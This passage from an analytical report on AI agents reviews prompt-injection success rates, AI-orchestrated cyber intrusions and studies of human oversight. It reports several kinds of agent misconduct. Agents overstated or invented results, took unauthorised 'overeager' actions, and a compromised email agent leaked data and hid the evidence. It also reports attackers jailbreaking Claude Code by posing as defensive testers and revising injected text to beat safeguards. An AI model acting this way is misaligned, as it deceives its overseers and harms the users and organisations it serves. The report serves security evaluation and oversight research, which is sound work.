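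Successful attacks also clustered in Anthropic's browser test of Fable 5.1, which included ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. Without added safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, all in ten scenarios. If the successes had been spread at random, about 26 scenarios would have had at least one.

The 63% figure is therefore probably too high for an attacker who keeps sending similar messages, though it may be too low for one who learns from each failure and changes the text. Repeated attempts also give the defender more chances to notice and block the attacker.

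When an attacker sends the same email to many people, the average number of successes doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent. At a 0.5% success rate, a thousand inboxes would yield five successes on average. But since every agent reads the same text, the attacker may well get no successes with most wordings and hundreds with one that works.

### Why do the tests disagree?

Older papers reported that attacks on agents that use a browser or a whole computer succeeded 42% to 98% of the time. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) notes that these figures mostly come from models no longer in use, and from the most vulnerable model in each paper. Saban rebuilt the attacks as hand-written templates and tried them on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None of 140 attempts on multi-step web tasks succeeded, which suggests a true success rate below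 about 2.6%.

Better models are only part of the explanation. Saban attributes much of the older attacks' success to text that automated training had tuned to work, which his templates did not reproduce. His result shows that copying the old kinds of attack no longer works on these browser agents, but a determined attacker might still succeed. The same two models failed in a coding test, where instructions planted in a "skill" (a set of directions an agent loads for a particular kind of job) succeeded up to 100% of the time. Saban concludes that developers have hardened models mainly against attacks in the browser, where testers have concentrated.

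Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that between 41.67% and 68.59% of attacks succeeded in the browser. They tested two shopping agents, running each on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and planted instructions in places that ordinary customers and sellers control, such as product reviews. The planted text was fixed in advance, so extra effort by the attacker can't explain the high rates. The models were older than those Saban tested, and an attack counted as successful even if the agent did nothing to hide it.

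The attackers' aims were also often close to what the user wanted. Planted text succeeded in 71% to 79% of runs when it promoted the kind of product the user was shopping for, and in 28% to 31% when it promoted a different kind. A shopping agent is supposed to read reviews and be influenced by them, so a dishonest recommendation is harder to recognise than an order to do something unrelated.

*On Task, Off Track* (2026) found a similar gap in newer models. In one set of tests, GPT-5.6 Sol followed planted instructions with a standard, fixed aim 0.8% of the time. The rate rose to 13.7% when the aim was a wrong result close to the user's task, but only to 2.1% when that nearby result was harmful. Models may have become good at refusing obviously harmful orders without becoming equally good at detecting when someone has steered them to a wrong answer.

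The table shows how much the attacker and the definition matter to the results for a single model, Claude Sonnet 5. The figures come from Anthropic and from *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test of agents that read web pages. Anthropic's figures are for the model without its added safeguards.

| Test of Claude Sonnet 5 | What the rate counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, browser: attacks written against an older model | Attempts | 0.28% |
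| Anthropic, coding: first automated attacker | Attempts | 0.3% |
| BrowseSafe++: original attack text | Tasks | 2.05% |
| BrowseSafe++: text revised over up to 64 attempts | Tasks with at least one success | 30.66% |
| Anthropic, coding: stronger automated attacker | Attempts | 19.47% |
| The same attacker, with 200 attempts per scenario | Scenarios with at least one success | 90% |

The 30.66% figure covers attacks with two different aims. Attacks that only tried to change the agent's answer succeeded on 40.57% of tasks, which is the relevant rate for someone who relies on an agent's research. Attacks that tried to make the agent change something in an application succeeded on 7.90%, and this rate is more relevant to someone worried about unauthorised purchases.

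For the other six models in BrowseSafe++, revising the text raised the attack success rate from at most 4% to between 65% and 95%. Part of that increase comes from having more attempts, but a test that replays old attacks can still make a model look far safer than it is. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a recent model resisted all the selected established test cases, but newly generated cases succeeded 17.5% of the time.

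The choice of judge makes a smaller difference. In *INFUSE* (2026), fixed rules counted 15.4% of runs as successful attacks, and an AI judge counted 19.6%. A difference that small can affect a close comparison between models, but it can't explain the gap between 0% and 98%.

A more capable model isn't always safer. INFUSE found that attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 but only 8.4% of the time against the smaller GPT-5-Nano. Greater skill can even expose an agent to more attacks, because a less skilled agent may get lost before it reaches the planted instruction. When Wang and colleagues started one shopping agent at the planted instruction, attacks succeeded in 97% of runs, compared with 71% when it had to find the instruction from the home page.

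The risk also depends on the program around the model. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the success rate by 27 percentage points in one of the two shopping agents and by less than one point in the other. So a company can't work out its risk from the model's score alone, and would have to test the whole agent it plans to use.

### How much do safeguards help?

The September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 gives rates with and without safeguards against prompt injection. The safeguards include "probes", which look for planted instructions in a tool's output before the model acts on it. In the browser test, they also included auto mode's check on the agent's actions.

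| Fable 5.1's setting | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 9.26% (31 of 40 scenarios) | 2.05% (18 of 40) |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Operating a screen | 0.07% (2 of 14) | 0.07% (2 of 14) |
| Browser | 2.64% (10 of 110) | 0% (0 of 110) |

The percentages are shares of attempts, and the brackets show how many scenarios had at least one success. In coding, the safeguards cut the stronger attacker's successful attempts by more than three quarters, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios.

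Both coding attackers were programs from Gray Swan, trained on the same 40 scenarios they attacked, and each had 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic regards the stronger one as a stress test rather than a realistic threat, since a real attacker usually can't practise on the exact system. That seems right for mass emails, but less so for a widely used coding agent, because an attacker can install the same product and practise on it in private.

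Nearly all the successful coding attacks were on requests handled by an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When a separate safety check flags a request to Fable 5.1 as possible hacking, it passes the request to Opus 4.8. All of the stronger attacker's successes came on requests passed on this way, and none came on the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This safeguard against misuse therefore seems to have made the agent easier to hijack. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Opus 4.8, though, because the check may have sent it the more dangerous attacks.

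The precision of the 0% browser result depends more on the 110 scenarios than on the 1,100 attempts, because successes cluster in a few scenarios. Zero successes in 110 independent scenarios would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.7%. The attacks were also developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and had not been revised to defeat Fable 5.1 with its safeguards. BrowseSafe++ shows how much such revision can change the result, though not for this combination of model and safeguards.

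Attack success rates can also change when testers update the attacks. The Decoder reported that attackers in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5. The September system card put the figure at 4.8%. By then the benchmark had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the model had also run with the safety check that can pass requests to an older model. The increase therefore doesn't mean that Opus 5 itself got worse.

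### Instructions that stay in the project

An attack on a coding agent can last longer than one delivered in a single email, because the agent may read a project's instruction file at the start of every session. Anyone who can change that file can try to influence all later work. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested agents whose instruction and memory files contained planted text. The two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus, never gave away access credentials, but the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 80% of trials. Attempts to make the agent use a tool without permission worked on almost all the models.

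The planted text often succeeds by looking like part of the job. In *SecPO* (2026), some of the attacks that still worked on a specially hardened model presented an unauthorised action as a step the user's task required. This resembles overeager behaviour, except that the attacker chose the extra step. In one set of 140 successful attacks in the paper, the agent also completed the user's task in 75, so a user who checked only whether the task was finished would miss those attacks.

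Hardening a model can also make attacks more expensive. In the same study, the average cost of a successful attack on an open model rose from $5.92 to $34.90 after the extra training. That may deter someone who hopes to steal a few dollars from each victim, but probably not someone who wants the access keys to a company's live systems.

### From tests to real losses

None of these rates measure how often attackers try. Dziemian and colleagues cite several cases in which security researchers successfully used prompt injection against products already in use. These cases show that the weakness exists outside test environments, but not how much criminals gain from it.

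A user's expected loss depends on how often the agent meets an attack, how often the attack succeeds and how much damage it does. Suppose one task in 100 exposes the agent to an attack, and a successful attack takes 6,000 minutes to fix (both invented figures). At a success rate of 0.5%, the average loss is 0.3 minutes per task, which hardly affects the time an agent saves. At 57%, the rate of the stronger coding attacker without safeguards, it is 34 minutes. The same agent could therefore be well worth using for someone who faces only crude mass emails, but not for a company that skilled attackers specifically target.

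## Do agents make criminals and spies more productive too?

Agents that complete long tasks with little supervision also help people who want to do harm. Here the attacker is the agent's own user, not a stranger who has hijacked it. Attackers may also supervise their agents less than other users do, because an agent's mistakes often have little consequence for them.

The break-even formula assumes that when an agent fails, the person does the task by hand. A criminal who doesn't care whom he robs can move on to the next victim. Suppose breaking into a company takes 40 hours by hand, while an agent needs 30 minutes of instructions and review and succeeds one time in ten (all invented figures). Someone who has to finish every job would spend an average of 36.5 hours on each, a saving of less than a tenth. A criminal who gives up on the failures needs ten attempts on average, or five hours of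 his own time, for each success. A spy who wants one particular ministry's files gains less, because he can't switch to another target.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. It persuaded the model to cooperate by pretending the work was defensive testing. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that the agents did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work of the intrusions.

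People chose the targets and made the main decisions after that: when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and which data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, the agent worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. This is close to the fourth level on Feng and colleagues' scale of autonomy, where the user mainly approves consequential actions.

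The 80–90% figure doesn't mean the group became five to ten times as productive. Anthropic inferred it from the number, speed and pattern of requests, so it may leave out work that people did elsewhere, such as building the software that coordinated the agents. The agents may also have done some searches that nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

The agents' false reports also wasted the group's time, just as such reports waste programmers' time. Anthropic found that the agents often overstated their results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check every claimed result, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

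Outsiders can't easily check this account, because it names no victims and lists none of the technical traces that other security teams could look for in their own records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it promotes the same models to defenders. The certification company AI CERTs mentions researchers who urge caution because there has been little independent validation, and The National (2026) quotes a social media user making a similar complaint about Anthropic's later claims. Neither source gives a reason to think the campaign didn't happen. The doubts matter most for the 80–90% figure, which nobody outside Anthropic can recalculate.

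### Confirmed cases since then

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Parts of it are easier to check because it lists technical traces for several cases and links one to a separate Microsoft report. The table compares four of these cases with the 2025 campaign.

| Who used the agents | Organisations targeted | Known result |
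|---|---|---|
| Suspected Chinese state group (2025) | About 30 | A handful of intrusions |
| Spies with apparent links to the Russian state | More than 20 | Stole email from at least eight organisations, among other data |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two students | About 50 | Took data from an education company and a government agency, and entered a retailer's systems |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 | Got into at least 14 |
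| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days | Failed to get the unreleased Claude model they wanted |

The activist, who worked alone, also built a search engine that let people look up supporters of a political movement in tens of millions of stolen records. Anthropic argues that campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That is plausible, but nobody knows how far the same attackers would have got without AI. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases, so they don't show what is typical.

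In one breach, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Some attackers avoided paying for the AI. The activist's agents ran for a month on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, which made the activity look like the customers' own.

The attackers gave their agents very different amounts of autonomy. The Russian spies made each targeting decision themselves, while other groups let agents work on several victims at once for hours or days. Across the cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic notes that several of the most serious breaches came from operations where a person directed every step. More autonomy made attacks cheaper and let one person run more of them, but it didn't determine how much harm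 each one did.

Agents also help people produce propaganda, though few people may read it. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and most of those Anthropic identified drew little visible response. As with apps and e-books, much more output brought little extra attention. The propaganda that reached the most people went out through state media that already had an audience.

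Anthropic separately studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of the accounts used AI to create attack tools, such as malware. Anthropic concludes that the most dangerous users now stand out more by how they organise AI's work than by their technical skill.

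Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC adds that none of the weaknesses involved are new. Anthropic similarly says that most of its own cases began with familiar problems such as stolen passwords and missing updates, although some attackers also used agents to find unknown flaws.

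### What agents can do in a test

Laboratory tests suggest that attackers could do much more with the best models than they did in the confirmed cases. In Anthropic's cyber cases, for instance, nobody used the company's strongest models.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. Its earlier network was weakly defended, and attacking it took 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reports, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

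AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from a much harder network, with stronger security and no planted way in. Without human help, the models had to take control of the systems in a fictional company's research division.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
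| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The run counts come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), which also reports that the fastest run cost about $50. The Astra models did original security research to get in, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. A model can meet OpenAI's definition of "Critical" by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

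Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automatic protection but no defenders, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, also reports that a configuration error let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Zorz adds that AISI had turned off one of Windows' security features for technical reasons. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most organisations' networks.

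AISI thinks the models could do better with better software around them, a bigger budget or a human guide. The 12 successes leave little doubt that GPT-6.2 Astra can beat this network under these conditions, but results from one network can't show what share of well-defended companies it could get into. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on challenges that include attacks on real software and hardware. The model succeeded on 39% of "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

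At $168 a run, an attacker could afford many failures. Someone who succeeded only once in 100 attempts would pay $16,800 for each success. The Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's report sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data.

However, criminals normally have to use these models with their safeguards in place. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests when testers tried to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A refusal may interrupt an attack, though a persistent attacker can try again. Safeguards are a weaker barrier in models that anyone can download and modify, and the NCSC says that attackers already use cheap open models. If open models become as capable as today's best models, attackers will have these abilities without the refusals.

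### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same skills to find flaws before attackers do. In Anthropic's tests before the model's release in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). Anthropic reports that some had gone unnoticed for decades. Fixes are also coming faster. The NCSC's chief executive said in a speech that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

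Finding a software flaw doesn't protect anyone until the maintainers fix it and users install the fix. Much of this work takes human time, as reviewing agents' code does. In Anthropic's programme, outside security firms check the model's findings before the maintainers receive them. Attackers can exploit the delay, and Anthropic describes criminals who rush to use a flaw once a fix has made it public. In DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), British officials who used AI to scan government code in weekly sessions also caution that a high test score doesn't always lead to real flaws being found and fixed.

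Formal verification could remove some flaws. It means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as never crashing with a memory error, for every input the proof covers. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Galois, a company with an interest in promoting verification, says in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* that AI can now automate the hardest and most time-consuming parts of the work.

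Proofs suit agents because they are easy to check. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the agent try again, so it doesn't matter if the agent makes things up along the way. This removes most of the time spent reviewing the proof itself from the break-even formula. A person still has to confirm that the proof covers the property that matters.

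A proof also covers only part of a system. The programming blog kirancodes describes how an automated test of a verified compression program found a memory error in the software the program ran on. Some proofs apply only to inputs up to a set size. Perfect code wouldn't stop someone from logging in with a stolen password, which is how many of the confirmed attacks began.

### Are attackers or defenders ahead?

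Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that attackers can use agents more freely than defenders can (reported in Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker can run an agent unsupervised on a victim's network and accept whatever breaks. A company that does the same on its own network risks losing its live data, as PocketOS did, so it has to spend time on oversight that the attacker can skip.

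Anthropic expects defenders to benefit more in the long run, because they can fix bugs in new code before it comes out, but thinks attackers could have the advantage at first. This forecast comes from a company that sells to defenders. Still, the reasoning is sound for new software, though less reassuring for old systems that nobody updates.

The incident data are inconclusive. In early November 2026 British officials said that the number of flaws found had surged, but that they had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both can be true, since attackers may be using AI for attacks they would have made anyway. In the short term, the organisations most at risk are probably those that are slow to install updates or careless with passwords, because agents let attackers try every one of them with little effort.

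## Can the person in charge notice when an agent goes wrong?

People generally notice when an agent's work visibly fails. But in experiments they missed most silent defects and most attacks on their agents, often while confident that they had checked well enough. Psychologists who studied factory automation described much of this problem decades before language-model agents existed.

### The ironies of automation

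Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, examined plants and aircraft where a control system did the routine work and a human operator took over when something went wrong. The operator still had to do the hardest part of the job, but without the practice that the easy parts used to provide. Skills fade without use, and an emergency takes more skill than normal running. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would not have that experience. Software teams that use agents could similarly be relying on developers who learned to program without them.

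Watching for rare failures is also very hard. According to Bainbridge, experiments on attention had shown that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, since their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge also argued that automatic systems should make their failures obvious to operators.

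An agent's supervisor often has an easier job than a plant operator, because a developer can read finished code at their own pace. The half-hour limit matters more to someone who watches an agent live. But automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output, may lead a reviewer to read the agent's work and believe it too readily. Reviewers may also stop reading approval prompts through habituation, which means that people respond less and less to something they meet repeatedly, such as a warning that nearly always proves harmless. Either could contribute to the 93% approval rate in Claude Code.

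### Silent defects in code that passes its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people each write six short Python functions with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks, had a silent defect in two, and failed visibly in two. Participants had to get the code through automatic tests before moving on, and the researchers told them that the tests covered only basic functionality.

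One function added up what each club member owed. The agent's code passed the tests but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen the mistake, because the total would have been the full charge instead of zero.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects that had usable results. They did better on the second set of three tasks, after seeing how their first three solutions had performed.

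| What participants did in tasks with a silent defect | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 28% | 51% |

Almost everyone checked something, but many of the checks could not have exposed the defect. In 23 cases, people only ran generic checks, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to check its own code. In another five, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it. The improvement in the second round came from better checks rather than more checks, though practice may have helped as well as the feedback.

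The study has no comparable repair rate for visible failures, because the failing tests included a comment that pointed to the problem and participants couldn't move on until the tests passed. The 61% miss rate for silent defects is somewhat higher than the 50% assumed in the break-even examples, but a reviewer who also sees visible failures would miss a smaller share of all bad results.

Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. The particular defect mattered even more than programming skill. Participants fixed the refund error in nine of 12 cases, but only one of 12 noticed that another function merged back-to-back classes in a timetable into a single booking.

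### Feeling watchful, acting watchful and finding the error

Dissanayake and colleagues measured how carefully people thought they had checked, what they did to check, and whether they fixed the defect, and found that these often didn't match. In 79% of the cases where participants missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. Average confidence was nearly as high for missed defects as for fixed ones, and it barely changed after people saw their first results.

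The time people spent on a task was a better guide to whether they fixed the defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. When they fixed it, they also spent more of that time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. This doesn't prove that slower work finds more errors, since fixing a defect takes time too.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. A company therefore couldn't identify its careful reviewers by asking people how thorough they felt. It couldn't rely on sensors either, because neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements reliably predicted who would find the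 defect.

A visible failure may make people more alert for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. This fits Bainbridge's concern about systems that usually work, but those 11 cases came from only six people. Over the whole experiment, participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already encountered a visible failure.

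### When an attacker has compromised the agent

A reviewer can find a defect by inspecting the code, but an attacker may design an agent's output to look normal. For *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recruited 303 people online and gave each of them three tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. A recruiting agent read a CV with a hidden note that inflated the candidate's qualifications. A travel agent added $10 to a competitor's fares. An email agent sent personal information to the attacker and then deleted the evidence.

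Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual. Of those given only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", and only 2.7% did so and also described the attack correctly. Suspicion may be enough to make someone stop and check, but they would need to understand what had gone wrong to repair the damage.

Both figures come from the group that saw only the disclaimer, not from all 303 people. Li and colleagues give the size of that group as 101 in one place and 183 in another. They also report that 85 people, or 28% of the total, perceived an attack, which is impossible if only 25% of people did so in the best group. The percentages are probably based on tasks, and each person did three.

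The experiment also had no properly working agents for comparison. Some people might have answered "unsure" about those too, so even 8.6% may overstate how many attacks people noticed.

### Which warnings helped, and why experts did no better

Other participants saw a stronger warning. Li and colleagues separate people with advanced technical expertise from everyone else when they report what share noticed something odd.

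| Warning | All | Technical experts | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disclaimer at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| A reminder with every answer | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| An alert that interrupted the work when output looked suspicious | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Only 24% of people noticed the disclaimer. The interrupting alert worked best when people could easily check the result. It raised detection from 6% to 40% when the agent wrote a cover letter, in which the attack left an oddly spelled word. Detection rose only from 8% to 15% when the agent compared fares, where the alert prompted people to check but didn't show them the correct price.

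Warnings can also reassure people. Participants who missed an attack despite a reminder or an alert often said they trusted the agent more afterwards, and one said the alert had improved their "overall sense of safety". These participants seem to have taken the warning as a sign that someone was looking after security.

The experiment gave the alerts an unrealistic advantage because every agent was compromised, so no alert could be a false alarm. In everyday use, most alerts might be false, and people would probably get used to dismissing them. The sessions lasted about 40 minutes, which was too short to show how quickly that would happen.

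Li and colleagues think experts did slightly worse because they judged the agent's output but trusted the process behind it. A skilled programmer might see that a recommended software package suits the job without asking how the agent chose it. The explanation is plausible, but the gaps of about three to four percentage points could easily be due to chance.

The result is consistent with the finding that better programmers fixed more silent defects. Their skill helped them test code they could see against written requirements. That skill helps less when an attacker has tampered with the material the agent read and the output makes sense given that material. Experts may therefore need to check the agent's sources as well as its conclusions.

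### Websites designed to mislead

Oversight did help in an experiment with deceptive websites. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 sites, each with one "dark pattern", a design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. For example, a box to share personal data is already ticked, or an extra item is added to a shopping basket. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator agent on the other eight.

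Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided the trap 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time when supervising the agent.

| Design | Person alone | Person supervising the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 46% | 82% |
| Extra item added to the basket | 70% | 100% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

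Results improved for ten designs, stayed the same for four and got worse for two. About 11 people faced each design in each condition, so the individual percentages are imprecise.

Some of this success was due to the agent. In a separate test without supervisors, Operator avoided 11 of the designs and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervised runs did worst on those same five. Asking a person to decide is a weak safeguard if that person can't see what is wrong with the option.

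Supervising an agent also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product or browser tab the agent had chosen. The screen showed the agent's plan beside its actions, and eight participants described switching back and forth between the two. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, which left them less attention for the website.

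People often avoided a trap by stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected. This protected them but left the task unfinished, which the avoidance rate doesn't account for. They also watched recorded videos, which they could pause or abandon, but they couldn't correct the agent, so the experiment can't show how well people would steer a live one.

### What should the screen show?

A better display might make errors easier to find. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies on this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and lists its steps with screenshots.

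In one task, people used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave the wrong answer. In the most common mistake, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. This happened six times, and only three people noticed. Participants found the full list of steps long and repetitive, so they could miss information that was on the screen.

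The researchers then tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text summary with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People recognized 39% of wrong answers as wrong with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the list. The list also took the longest, nearly nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

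The flowchart did badly partly because people can miss a mistake in one step of a sensible plan. When people accepted wrong answers, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can visit the right website, search in the right place and still read the wrong price.

In the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the list of requirements and assumptions to the detailed steps and compared this version with the original display.

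| Result | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements of the agent's answer | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people correctly rejected an answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display seems to have saved time, but the gain in accuracy is too small to distinguish from chance. The increase in misplaced confidence is worrying. The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed, because a requirement got a tick whenever the agent recorded it as met, even if the agent was wrong.

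The list of assumptions was probably the most promising part. In the aquarium task, the agent had assumed that the family didn't live in Washington state, where residents pay a different price, and only two people noticed. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. Dissanayake and colleagues similarly suggest showing which requirements the tests don't check. These displays would direct attention to gaps in the agent's work, but researchers still need to show that they help people catch more errors.

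### Would people check more carefully if it mattered?

In all these experiments, the tasks were invented and missing an error had no consequences for the participants. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants said the tasks "felt low stakes" and that they would check more if a task were important. In separate interviews, regular AI users also said they checked high-value work more closely. Checking other work less closely can be a sensible way to save time, but it means the 39% repair rate can't be applied directly to, say, a bank's payment system.

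But people can match their checking to the stakes only if they know how well they have checked. Most of those who missed a silent defect thought their solution was right, so many would have seen no reason to keep checking. Li and colleagues' participants rated a medical task as the most serious of the nine, yet noticed the attack in only 7.3% of cases. The patient was fictional, so this doesn't show how carefully they would check if the patient were real. In everyday work, though, developers whose systems could cause serious harm reported approving more actions without close review than other developers did, which suggests that high stakes don't guarantee careful checking.

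Other features of the experiments may have made errors easier to find than they are at work. Two thirds of the tasks in the coding study contained a defect, so participants had more reason to be suspicious than someone whose agent nearly always succeeds. The functions were short, and participants knew researchers were recording them. But developers at work often know their code well, can ask colleagues, and may have days to find a problem. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how oversight fails than of how often it fails in a particular workplace.

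### The legal duty of human oversight

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the European Union's AI Act, developers must design AI systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act would probably cover a recruiting agent like the one in Li and colleagues' experiment, but probably not an agent that writes ordinary business software.

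The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. For systems built into products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national frameworks for supervision and compliance checks.

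The Act also requires developers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this requirement is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on developers neglects how design and working conditions cause the bias. For example, a company that uses a well-designed agent can still give its reviewers too little time.

The experiments give some support to this criticism. Most people in Li and colleagues' study didn't notice the disclaimer, and those who felt confident about spotting AI problems were no better at noticing attacks than those who didn't feel confident. A written notice about automation bias might therefore do little to improve oversight, although none of these experiments tested one.

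Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. To get better evidence that oversight works, a developer could plant known errors in realistic tasks, as Dissanayake and colleagues did, and count how many the intended users find and fix in the time they would have at work.

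## What can replace approving every step, and what does it cost?

A company can limit what an agent can damage, settle more questions before work starts, or have a program instead of a person check the agent's actions. Each safeguard handles some failures better than others, so products usually combine several.

| Safeguard | Honest mistakes | Overeager actions | Prompt injection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
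| Isolated environment | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage; can keep data from leaving | Setup, and tasks that need outside access |
| Narrow permissions | Block some | Block many | Block many | Upkeep, and agents that get stuck |
| Undo and backups | Reverse many | Reverse many | Can't recall leaked data | Storage, and data newer than the last copy |
| Review of a plan | Catches misunderstandings | Helps if the agent keeps to the plan | Little help if the attack comes later | Reading time |
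| Agent stops to ask | Helps if the agent is unsure | Helps if the agent sees the limit | Little help | Interruptions and waiting |
| Automated filter | Blocks some | Blocks most | Blocks some | Missed actions, false alarms, delay |
| Separating outside text from decisions | Little help | Prevents unplanned steps | Prevents added actions, but not false information | Lost tasks and more computing |

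### Isolated environments and narrow permissions

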